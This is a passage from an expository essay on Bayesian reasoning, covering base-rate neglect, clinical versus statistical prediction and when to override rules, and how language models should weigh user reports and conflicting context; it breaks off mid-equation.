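Some critics think the problems are hard mainly because they use percentages. The Harvard question becomes much easier in whole numbers. Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so about 1 in 51 people who test positive has the disease. In the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that people reason much better with such counts, which they call natural frequencies. The counts already include the base rate, so the only remaining step is a division.

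In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) makes the stronger claim that most of the supposed errors don't violate probability theory, partly because researchers have confused the probability of a single case with a relative frequency. If probabilities are only frequencies in groups, there is no correct probability that Jack is an engineer. This defense is of little use to someone who has to give advice. A person who tests positive has to decide what to do about a single case, and only about 2% of people who get the same result under the same conditions are ill.

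A more practical objection is that participants may suspect the experimenter didn't choose the sketches at random. The figures of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers are the right prior only if the sketches are a random draw from the 100, so a participant with that suspicion has good reason to give the figures less weight. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) found that people's use of the base rate in this problem depends on whether they understand the sampling to be random.

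*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) reviewed the literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is about frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case. This is compatible with the original experiment, where the base rate did have an effect, though far too small a one. The effect was 5 percentage points, but if one group put a sketch at 50%, the other group's answer should have differed by 34 points.

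Koehler also argues that researchers may count reasonable answers as errors if they apply Bayes' rule mechanically, without checking its assumptions or asking what people are trying to achieve. Real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. In some environments the details of a case already contain the same information as the base rate, so ignoring the base rate does not make the answer less accurate. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's article, distinguishes being required to adopt a base rate as one's probability from being permitted to. Someone who knows only that 15% of a city's cabs are Blue has little reason to choose any other prior, but would have a better one if they also knew which company serves the district where the accident happened.

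Another commentary, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), accepts much of Koehler's critique but defends laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard as useful. That seems right for problems like the Harvard question, which gives all the information needed for the calculation. A different prior could explain an answer of 95% only if it gave the person a 50% chance of being ill before the test.

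### Why people sometimes update too little

Before the research on base-rate neglect, many psychologists believed that people make the opposite mistake and give new evidence too little weight. In a typical experiment, participants saw beads drawn from an urn and judged how likely the urn was to be each of two kinds. Their estimates were nearly always less extreme than Bayes' rule required, a finding known as conservatism.

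Bar-Hillel compared the two errors by asking people to imagine ten urns. In "blue" urns 75% of the beads are blue, and in "red" urns 75% are red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws four beads. Three beads of one color and one of the other have a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the first color. Participants estimated the probability that the urn was blue:

| Urns | Beads drawn | Correct answer | Most common answer |
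|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blue, 2 red | 3 blue, 1 red | 97% | 75% |
| 5 blue, 5 red | 3 blue, 1 red | 90% | 75% |
| 8 blue, 2 red | 1 blue, 3 red | 31% | 25% |
| 5 blue, 5 red | 1 blue, 3 red | 10% | 25% |

The most common answer was the share of blue beads in the sample, whatever the mix of urns. Only a minority of participants gave it in each version, but it shows how one habit can lead to either error. With equal numbers of urns, answering 75% or 25% is too cautious, because the four beads justify a more extreme answer. When most urns are blue and most beads are red, 25% is too low, because it ignores the mix of urns.

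The cab problem combines a lopsided base rate with one fairly weak piece of evidence, so people who answer with the figure attached to the evidence move too far from the base rate. Urn experiments typically use even priors and several draws whose strength multiplies, so people who answer this way move too little. Bar-Hillel concludes that a researcher can produce either result by changing the strength of the evidence relative to the base rate. Giving all evidence less weight would therefore be the wrong way to correct for base-rate neglect.

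### Base rates about groups of people

In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the base rate. People also have their own beliefs about base rates for men and women, and they may use these readily while objecting when somebody else does. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, asked participants to imagine a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. One group judged the man and gave him, on average, a 69% chance of being the doctor. Another group judged the woman and gave her 30%. Each group then learned that the person they had judged had performed surgery. This is strong evidence that the person is the doctor but not proof, since some nurses perform minor operations such as removing skin cancers.

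The averages rose to 86% for the man and 78% for the woman. The researchers also asked what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery, and calculated from each participant's own figures what the answers should have been. The calculated answers averaged 88% for the man and 72% for the woman. Participants used gender, but the gap between their answers for the man and the woman was only about half as large as their own estimates implied.

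In another experiment, 199 people learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then rated a statement by "Person X" that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The average rating was 2.3 on scales from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was. In a further experiment, participants could share 30 cents with Person X. They gave an average of 4 cents if X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor and 10 cents if X had said the two were equally likely. The reaction was much weaker when the jobs were butcher, firefighter and construction worker.

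Finally, 348 people did both tasks. They thought a man who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was more likely to be the pilot than a woman who had done the same (90% versus 68%). They then gave Person X an average rating of 3.3 for the statement about doctors. Even those who gave X the lowest possible ratings had judged the man more likely to be the pilot.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated these experiments with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the main test, which used 840 conversations with each model, the model estimated whether the man or the woman was the pilot, updated its estimate after the message about air traffic control, answered some unrelated questions, and then rated Person X. Both models initially expected the man to be the pilot more strongly than people did, and both updated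 in the right direction. They then judged X more harshly than people did. The median human ratings were 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 on all four scales and Claude's were 1. Unlike people, the models were just as harsh when the jobs were butcher, firefighter or construction worker. In a game with imaginary money, Claude gave X nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who had called the man and the woman equally likely, while GPT-4o gave about the same to both.

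The models' own figures weaken Vitali and Banaji's charge of hypocrisy. In a separate experiment on the doctor and the nurse, both models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would certainly be the doctor, whether man or woman, and Person X's statement would be wrong. The models could then rate X as inaccurate without contradicting themselves, though this hardly explains why Claude rated X as extremely unfair in every conversation. The 0% figure may be the more basic fault, because it makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so that no base rate, however extreme, could affect the answer. Most of the human participants allowed for a few exceptions.

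People's criticism of Person X might also be consistent with Bayes' rule. Cao and colleagues point out that both a sexist and a statistician could make X's statement, and participants may reasonably think sexists are more common. That could justify a low opinion of X's motives, but it wouldn't make the statement inaccurate.

### Is it fair to judge a person by a group rate?

The moral objection is that people who have done the same thing deserve the same judgment. Unequal priors make this impossible unless the evidence is conclusive. With the average priors of 69% and 30%, the woman would need evidence about five times as strong as the man's to reach the same probability of being the doctor. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that women have to meet a higher standard to demonstrate competence. The woman is not responsible for the low rate, which reflects other people's careers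 and perhaps past discrimination. Employers who act on it may hire fewer women and so help keep the rate low. Cao and colleagues raise a similar worry about criminal trials, where jurors may use group membership to assess guilt even though this is illegal.

The best reply is that ignoring an accurate rate also harms people, often the same people the objection is meant to protect. A doctor who refused to consider a patient's age or sex would miss more disease. People can also accept that a rate is true and still have a rule against using it. A court can exclude the rate from a verdict because equal treatment matters more there than a small gain in accuracy.

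How much weight to give a group rate therefore depends partly on what the judgment is for. When a woman asks about her own symptoms, the rate for women of her age helps answer her question. When an employer asks whether to believe her qualifications, the employer gets most of the benefit of a more accurate guess, while she bears much of the harm if it is wrong. It is then reasonable to give the group rate little or no weight, and better still to get evidence that makes it unimportant. If checking a medical register has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability ends up above 99.7% for both the man and the woman.

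### When a model should give a stated base rate little weight

A model neglects the base rate if its answer barely changes when the base rate changes a lot and everything else stays the same, as happened in the experiment with lawyers and engineers. This is an error only if the stated rate is a suitable prior for the case. It was suitable in the Harvard question because participants were told to assume they knew nothing about the person's symptoms. Suppose instead that a user reports the same positive result and quotes the same rate of 1 in 1,000, but took the test because of symptoms, and that one in ten patients with those symptoms has the disease. The prior odds are then 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 20, so the probability of disease is about 69%, not 2%. A model that used the quoted rate would give an answer that looked careful but was far too low.

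A base rate also adds nothing when another figure already includes it. Bar-Hillel notes that if records show what share of people with a sign have a certain condition, that share is the answer for someone with the sign. For example, if 70% of the people who get a particular test result at a clinic have the disease, a new patient there with that result has about a 70% chance of having it. Multiplying by the disease's base rate would count the base rate twice.

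The witness's 80% in the cab problem is the share of Blue cabs that the witness calls Blue. It is easy to mistake for the share of cabs called Blue that really are Blue, which is 41% and is the correct answer to the problem. When a user says that a test is "90% accurate", a model needs to find out which of these two shares the number describes before deciding whether the base rate still matters.

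## When to override a statistical rule

The problems in those experiments included all the numbers needed to solve them. Outside the laboratory, people usually know some facts about a case but have no likelihood ratios for most of them. They can combine the facts in their heads, which psychologists call the clinical method, or apply a fixed rule derived from recorded outcomes, which is the actuarial method. A good rule already accounts for the base rate and the most informative details, but the person using it still has to decide whether something about the case justifies departing from it.

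### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a rule had predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or prisoners' behavior on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the rule did at least as well as the experts in every study, although many of the rules were far from the best possible.

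Meehl was asking how best to combine facts of any kind. A rule can use an expert's impressions as well as test scores. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of a rule for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The rule used 30 ratings, some as vague as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral". The researcher set the weights by judgment, based on earlier studies. The rule predicted which of five outcomes each of 343 patients would have, and it was right about 81% of the time. The psychiatric staff, who made their predictions at a conference before treatment, were right about 45% of the time.

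Experts can therefore notice the right things and still combine them badly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives another example. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was untreatable at the time. They rated nine features of each slide, as well as its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival.

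### What makes a comparison fair

Meehl set two main conditions for a fair test of an expert against a statistical rule. Both should have the same information, and researchers should test the rule on cases they did not use to build it. Researchers usually follow the second condition because a formula with many adjustable weights can closely fit chance patterns in one sample and then fail on the next.

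A fair comparison between experts and a statistical rule requires both to predict for the same cases. In a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, prison psychiatrists left many cases undecided, while the rule made a prediction for every prisoner. Experts who can skip the hard cases will look more accurate than they are. Predictions can also affect the outcome. If hospital staff expect a patient to become violent and take precautions that work, a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

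Many studies don't meet the first condition because they give the experts extra information. That information can't explain why experts do no better than the rule, but when they do better, it is unclear whether they combined the facts well or simply knew more. For example, Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which an intensive care doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severe illness. Two years later, other researchers showed that a new version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did.

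Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, doubt that extra information always helped the experts. Researchers often gave the rule a short list of useful predictors, while the experts had to find these among many other facts. The dilution effect suggests that this may have handicapped the experts. But experts face the same handicap in ordinary work, as does a chatbot reading a long message, so comparing experts with rules is still a useful guide to practice.

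### How much better the rules do

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published the best-known single comparison of a statistical rule with expert judges in 1965. His rule used scores from a personality questionnaire to tell neurosis from psychosis. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the average judge and 67% for the best.

People do worse than a rule even when they know what it predicts. In a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov of deterioration associated with brain damage, a rule was right in 83% of cases, while groups of clinicians were right in 58% to 63%. When the clinicians also saw the rule's result, they improved to between 68% and 75%, which was still less accurate than the rule alone.

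Dawes and colleagues describe a similar experiment on baseball. Participants had to pick which candidates had won a most valuable player award, and the researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Using this rule every time would have given 14 correct answers out of 20. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often.

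In a 2000 meta-analysis, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons, of experts and statistical rules. They counted a study as favoring one method only if the difference was at least about as large as 60% correct versus 50%. By this standard, 64 studies favored the rule, 64 were roughly ties, and 8 favored the experts. Training and experience made little difference. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, the experts fell further behind when they used interviews and came closer to the rule when they used medical data. A 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners also found a fairly small overall advantage for statistical methods, with a 13% gain in accuracy in the most stringent studies.

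Rules tie with experts in nearly half of the results, so they don't usually win by a wide margin, and much of the practical case for a rule is that it does as well for less money. Rules can also be poor predictors in absolute terms. In a study of prisoners paroled in Pennsylvania, a rule based on offense type, earlier convictions and prison misconduct had a correlation of only 0.22 with how they later behaved, where 1 is perfect prediction. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06. A rule like this is worth following but will still be wrong about many people, which makes it tempting to look for exceptions.

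### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of a justified exception. A sociologist's formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilized in a hip cast. Keeping the prediction at 84% would be absurd. Such facts are called broken-leg cues after this example, and they are usually too rare for a rule to include.

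One can't dismiss such facts just because each is rare. Grove and Meehl point out that there are many of them, and together they may apply to a sizable share of cases. But they also argue that people are too quick to treat ordinary facts as broken legs. People remember when an exception would have prevented a mistake, and forget that making exceptions also causes mistakes.

Dawes was on the committee that chose psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. A rule based on grades and test scores could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. Before relying on the rule, Dawes told the other members that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, but he secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a special strength. The committee didn't rate any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission.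 For each of them, someone above the cutoff had a comparable strength. Their strengths had looked like reasons for an exception only because Dawes had considered these applicants on their own.

### The break-even condition

When a person and a rule agree, they are equally accurate, so only their disagreements matter. Suppose the prediction is yes or no, the person disagrees with the rule in a share $d$ of cases, and the person is right in a share $q$ of those. Then

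$$\text{person's accuracy} = \text{rule's accuracy} + d(2q - 1).$$

Overrides improve accuracy only if $q$, the share of them that are correct, is more than one half. In Goldberg's study, the average judge was 8 percentage points less accurate than the rule. If that judge disagreed with the rule on 20% of cases (an invented figure), the judge was right in only 30% of the disagreements.

Errors can also differ in cost. Let $G$ be the average benefit of correcting a wrong prediction and $L$ the average loss from spoiling a right one. Overrides do more good than harm when

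$$qG > (1-q)L, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

The threshold for acting described earlier also applies to overriding a statistical rule. If correcting a wrong prediction does three times as much good as spoiling a right one does harm, overrides are worthwhile as long as more than 25% of them are right. When there are more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. The simplest approach then is to count the corrected and spoiled cases and multiply each count by the good or harm done per case.

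Bayes' rule shows how strong a detail must be to justify an override. Suppose the rule is right with probability $a$ in cases of this kind, and let $LR$ be how many times more common the detail is when the rule is wrong than when it is right. The condition becomes

$$LR > \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{L}{G}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, a detail needs a likelihood ratio above about 2.3 to justify overriding a rule that is right 70% of the time. The threshold rises to 5.25 for Meehl's moviegoing formula, which is right 84% of the time, and to 19 for a rule that is right 95% of the time. The hip cast would justify overriding any of these rules, but a weaker detail might justify overriding only the less accurate ones.

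Grove and Meehl use the same arithmetic to argue that experts' exceptions tend to be wrong. If the exceptions were usually right, experts would do better than the rules overall, and they don't. But in the studies that ended in a tie, the experts must have been right in about half of their disagreements with the rule. Also, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, many disagreements aren't deliberate exceptions. Experts may weigh the usual facts badly or inconsistently. Their deliberate exceptions could be mostly right and still be outnumbered by these errors, in which case forbidding exceptions would make the experts less accurate. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether deliberate exceptions are mostly right. They suggested that, if they are, experts should keep making them but set a high threshold.

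### A checklist for overrides

People seldom know $q$ or the likelihood ratio when they have to decide. But the hip cast has some features that most supposed exceptions lack, and these can serve as a checklist:

1. The fact is rare. A common fact was present in many of the cases behind the rule, so the rule's accuracy already reflects it to some extent, and researchers could have tested whether adding it helped.
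2. Someone has verified the fact. Anyone can see a hip cast, but a claim that a person is "unmotivated" is itself an uncertain judgment.
3. The rule doesn't already use the fact, or something closely related to it. Otherwise the override counts the same evidence twice.
4. The fact affects the outcome through a known mechanism. People who disagree about psychology still agree about what a hip cast does to someone's ability to walk.

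Suppose the town's only movie theater burned down on Thursday. This fact passes every test for overriding the formula, and Professor X will not be going to the movies. Suppose instead that a colleague says Professor X has been gloomy since a divorce. The colleague may be wrong, divorce is common, and gloomy people might go to the movies either less or more, so the formula's prediction should change little. Rarity only explains how a good rule could leave out a fact with a strong effect.

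A fact that fails part of the checklist can still justify an override if records show that similar overrides turned out well. Without such records, people tend to rely on the successes they remember.

### Overrides in courts, hiring and hospitals

The most detailed evidence on real overrides comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain them.

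Some of these overrides reflect different values, since a judge may accept more risk to keep fewer people in jail. To separate this from errors of prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it from the people whom lenient judges released, because defendants were assigned to judges roughly at random.

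On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen which defendants to release, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The two groups of judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, in similar cases. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released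 fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next, while the better judges showed no such reaction. According to the NBER summary, the less accurate judges' release rate fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods.

This is evidence that overriding can help, and the better judges' reasons fit the checklist reasonably well. A defendant's ability to pay bail, for instance, can be checked and is obviously relevant to what happens next. But the survey shows only what judges said they considered, so it can't establish which of those considerations made them more accurate.

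Hiring managers also tend to make poor exceptions. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who seemed to go against the test more ended up with worse hires on average. Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade publication, reported a comparison from an earlier version of the study. Managers sometimes hired an applicant with a middling "yellow" score while higher-scoring "green" applicants were available, then hired the greens later for other openings. The greens stayed about 8% longer than the yellows, or roughly a week given a median stay of three months. However, length of stay is only part of what makes a good hire, and managers might reply that they were choosing more productive people.

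A high override rate doesn't by itself show bad judgment. Kusterbeck (2023), in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid*, quotes informatics professor Dean Sittig, who says that doctors override more than 90% of the recommendations from most clinical decision systems. Designers usually set these systems to warn too often so that they miss as little as possible, and emergency doctors often know something about the patient that the computer does not. Most of these overrides may well be right, but overriding could still do more harm than good overall if the few warnings doctors wrongly dismiss concern the sickest patients.

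Emergency doctors' decisions show why one might want a rule anyway. Economists used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital to build a model of patients' heart attack risk, then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions about whom to test. By the usual standards of cost-effectiveness, 62% of the tests were not worth doing. The same doctors also failed to test many high-risk patients who later suffered serious harm or died.

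Results elsewhere in medicine are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from the treatment guidelines. Other researchers found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. That finding doesn't show that departing from the guidelines made them healthier.

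### The case for the expert

Much of Meehl's evidence concerns predictions that an expert makes once, from a fixed set of facts, but a doctor making a diagnosis can often gather more facts along the way. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, Meehl thought that every bad idea reduces accuracy in a single prediction, but that someone who can keep talking to a patient can test a bad idea and drop it with little harm. A doctor's hunches may be wrong more than half the time and still be useful if the doctor checks each one with a quick question.

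Statistical rules have a weaker record in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few studies comparing rules with doctors' judgment, and the rules were rarely better. Usually one method missed fewer cases of disease while the other correctly spared more people further tests. The review attributes these differences mainly to where each method sets its threshold, so the better choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

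Experts can also use theory to predict outcomes in cases that nobody has recorded. A pharmacist who knows that one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another can warn about the combination without any data on its outcomes. Likewise, no one needs a study of moviegoers with broken legs to predict that someone in a hip cast will miss the movie. This is a strong argument for overriding a rule where the theory is good, as in much of pharmacology, but it is much weaker when predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime or do well in a job.

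Experts may also do better than a rule when ordinary facts combine in unusual ways and there are few records of similar cases, because they might recognize a pattern that a simple weighted sum would miss. There is little evidence that this happens often. Grove and Meehl found that, with one very large study excluded, formulas that allowed facts to interact had an advantage of only about two percentage points over those that didn't. Dawes and colleagues report that the part of experts' judgments that a weighted sum can't reproduce, which should include any feel for patterns, is unrelated to accuracy.

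Experts have a better case for overriding a rule when it leaves out something people care about. A test that predicts how long workers will stay does not measure how good they are at the job, and a rule for recommending surgery may not account for how much a patient dreads it. An expert can then accept the rule's prediction and still reject its recommendation. Someone who doesn't separate the two may doubt a sound prediction because they dislike the recommendation.

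An expert who knows something relevant can use it without overriding the rule. In a business study that Dawes and colleagues discuss, Blattberg and Hoch recommended giving equal weight to a model and a manager because managers had information the models lacked. Dawes and colleagues prefer to add the expert's information to the rule, even if it is only an overall impression, and use the outcomes to determine how much weight it deserves. They also reject the complaint that rules are rigid, because researchers can update a rule as results come in, while many experts never find out whether their predictions were right. Their approach works well for an institution with many similar cases, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today how much weight to give a fact no one has recorded before.

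### Is a language model a clinician or an actuary?

In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl defined a method as actuarial only if someone has specified it in advance and based it on relationships established from real outcomes. A computer that reproduces an expert's reasoning merely automates clinical judgment. Grove and Meehl likewise warn that actuarial procedures are only a subset of mechanical ones. A language model is therefore not actuarial just because it is a mathematical function with fixed weights, fitted to far more text than any expert could read.

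A chatbot answering an ordinary question is closer to a clinician than to a statistical rule. Its default answer comes from what people write and what earned reward in training, and neither is a record of how similar cases turned out. Nobody decided beforehand which facts in the user's message should count, or by how much. The answer may also change if the user words the same facts differently, much as a clinician may judge the same case differently from one day to the next.

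Grove and colleagues, however, counted any computer program with exactly reproducible predictions as a mechanical method, and developers can run a language model that way. This removes some of the inconsistency that makes human experts less accurate. But a consistent method can repeat the same errors, and a rule deserves deference because of its record on real cases. If researchers kept a model and its instructions unchanged and tested it on thousands of cases with known outcomes, it would have such a record for cases of that kind. They would need to test it again whenever the developer changed the model.

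Without such a test, the research on overrides is no reason to favor a model's default answer. The break-even condition requires $a$, the probability that the rule is right, and for most default answers no one has measured it. When a user's question involves no statistical rule, a model should not dismiss an unusual detail on the grounds that exceptions to such rules are usually wrong. But a model that departs from its default is also using clinical judgment, and may be as prone to seeing false exceptions as the bail judges were.

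Where a validated rule exists, a model may do best to use it. To use the Wells score for blood clots, for example, a chatbot could ask for the facts the score requires, calculate it with ordinary software, and explain what the result means. The Hodgkin's study divided the work similarly, with observers reporting the details and a formula combining them. Dividing the work this way uses the model's advantage in reading a long, disorganized message and leaves the weighing of its contents to the rule, which does that better.

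Such a rule can be simple. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe one called Take The Best, which compares two options one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first cue that distinguishes them. In computer simulations it has sometimes been more accurate than formulas that use all the cues. But someone has to put the cues in roughly the right order, which takes good data on past cases.

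A statistical rule may be less accurate for users who differ from the people on whom researchers tested it. Grove and Meehl think this worry is often exaggerated. They argue that if a rule was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places and lost 10% in a new one, it would probably still be more accurate than they are. Their argument seems reasonable for two similar clinics, but less so for chatbot users who examine themselves at home, because a rule designed for a doctor's observations may not work with a user's own.

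The model might also override the rule's result too readily. To reduce this risk, developers can have the model give the rule's answer first and then separately state any reason for departing from it. They can then collect the overrides and check them against outcomes where those are available. The checklist can help the model decide which reasons are good enough, but a chatbot will often struggle to meet its requirement that someone has verified the fact. Even for something as visible as a hip cast, a chatbot usually has only the user's word.

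## Deciding whether to believe what the user supplies

A user who reports a detail may be mistaken, guessing or lying. How much the detail should change the answer therefore depends on how often such reports are true and on what the detail would show if it were true.

### How errors limit the strength of a report

Suppose a detail would settle a question completely, because everyone for whom the claim is true has it and nobody else does. The model learns of it from a person who reports such things correctly 80% of the time. If the claim is true, this person reports the detail 80% of the time. If it is false, they still report it 20% of the time. The report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, even though the detail itself would be conclusive. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, give the general limit. A report from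 someone who is right with probability $q$ (above one half) has a likelihood ratio of at most

$$\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The limit is 19 for someone who is right 95% of the time and 99 for someone who is right 99% of the time. A report of a weak detail is even weaker evidence than the detail itself. For example, a detail that is present in 75% of cases when the claim is true and 25% when it is false has a ratio of 3. If a person who is right 80% of the time reports it, the ratio falls to (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), or about 1.9.

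The formula assumes that people err equally often in both directions. More generally, the limit is the share of people with the detail who report it, divided by the share of people without it who report it anyway. Hardly anyone claims to be in a hip cast when they aren't. If one in 1,000 people without a cast would claim to have one, and nine in ten people with a cast would mention it, the limit is 900. A rare fact that is hard to be wrong about can therefore remain strong evidence even when the user's word is the only support for it.

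It is much easier to be wrong about having a penicillin allergy. About 10% of people say they have one. *Validity of self-reported penicillin allergies* (Hoe and Liem, 2016) reviewed the records of 284 patients who went to an allergy clinic to have a reported penicillin allergy assessed. Tests confirmed the allergy in only 23 of them (8.1%). If the same were true of everyone who reports the allergy, about 0.8% of all people would report it correctly and 9.2% would report it falsely. Even if everyone with the allergy reported it, the report would be only about 11 times as common among them as among people without it.

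An 8% chance of allergy is still enough to change the advice, since a severe reaction can kill and a doctor can usually prescribe something else. But *Implementing PEN‐FAST for penicillin allergy delabeling in a high‐prevalence population* links false reports of allergy to drug resistance and longer hospital stays. A good answer would tell the user to avoid penicillin for now and to ask about being tested.

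### What users know best

*Patients’ acceptance of a penicillin allergy de-labelling programme in primary care* explains that people often wrongly believe they are allergic to penicillin because they mistake a side effect of the drug, or a rash from the infection itself, for an allergic reaction. Since a user may be right about a rash but wrong about its cause, a model should give more credence to "I got a rash after taking penicillin", which is an observation, than to "I'm allergic to penicillin", which adds a diagnosis.

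Users are usually the best source on their own age, symptoms and purpose. A model's knowledge of people in general provides only a base rate, which doesn't contradict what one user reports. If a user says they retired at 34, the model might consider whether they mistyped, but it has no better information about when they retired.

*Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested how models, including GPT-4o, handle sentences such as "I believe that p" when p is false, and found that they often treated the sentence as an error to correct. A user can be wrong about p and still be right about believing it, and a model may need to acknowledge the belief before it can usefully dispute p.

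Claims about the world are different, because the model may have a competing answer. If a user writes that South Africa has no malaria, the model should weigh that statement against the many sources from which it learned otherwise. When a user pastes in a document, its reliability depends mostly on who wrote it. A pasted laboratory report is probably more accurate than the user's memory of the result, but copying an anonymous forum post faithfully doesn't make it more accurate.

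### When the context contradicts the model

Researchers call the text a model receives along with a question its context. Most experiments on conflicts between context and learned knowledge put a false statement in the context and record whether the model repeats it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports one such experiment, which gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. When one sentence with a wrong answer came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted that answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98% of the time.

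The models resisted more if they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. Claude then switched to the wrong answer 85% of the time, ranging from 95% for the most obscure subjects to 72% for the best known. Some of this deference is reasonable, though it is harder to defend when the fact is famous. Without any context, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so an unknown source might well be more accurate than the model about an obscure film.

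Instructions affected the answers far more than fame did. On 100 of the questions, all five models adopted the wrong answer essentially every time when instructed to use only the document. When instructed to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. The stronger models can resist a false statement, but such an instruction helps only if its writer knows which source is better.

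### Why no fixed rule is best

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show what goes wrong when a developer decides in advance which source a model should follow. In their analysis, a system scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. It should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts that are right. A fixed rule ignores $\pi$, so it has one average score on right contexts, $S(1)$, and another on wrong ones, $S(0)$. Its overall score is

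$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi) S(0),$$

which is a straight line. This assumes that only the share of right contexts changes, and that the right contexts and the wrong ones are otherwise the same as before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's memory is right on 70% of questions whatever the context says. Always answering from memory scores 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, for every value of $\pi$. Always following the context scores 2$\pi$ − 1, which is 0 when half the contexts are right and 0.8 when 90% are. Someone who knew $\pi$ would use memory when it was below 0.7 and the context when it was above, so their score would stay at 0.4 until $\pi$ reached 0.7 and then rise. With more rules to choose from, the best score at each $\pi$ is the highest of many lines, so it always forms a convex curve, one that bends upward. A fixed rule can match the best score at some values of $\pi$ but can never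 exceed it.

An obvious improvement is to let the model adjust to each case, for example by how strongly the two sources disagree. One can measure this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word with and without the context. But the usual measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is symmetric, so its value stays the same if one swaps the two sets of probabilities. A right context that contradicts a wrong memory can produce exactly the same value as a wrong context that contradicts a right memory. In Bayesian terms,

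$$\frac{P(\text{context right} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{memory right} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{context right})}{P(\text{memory right})} \times LR,$$

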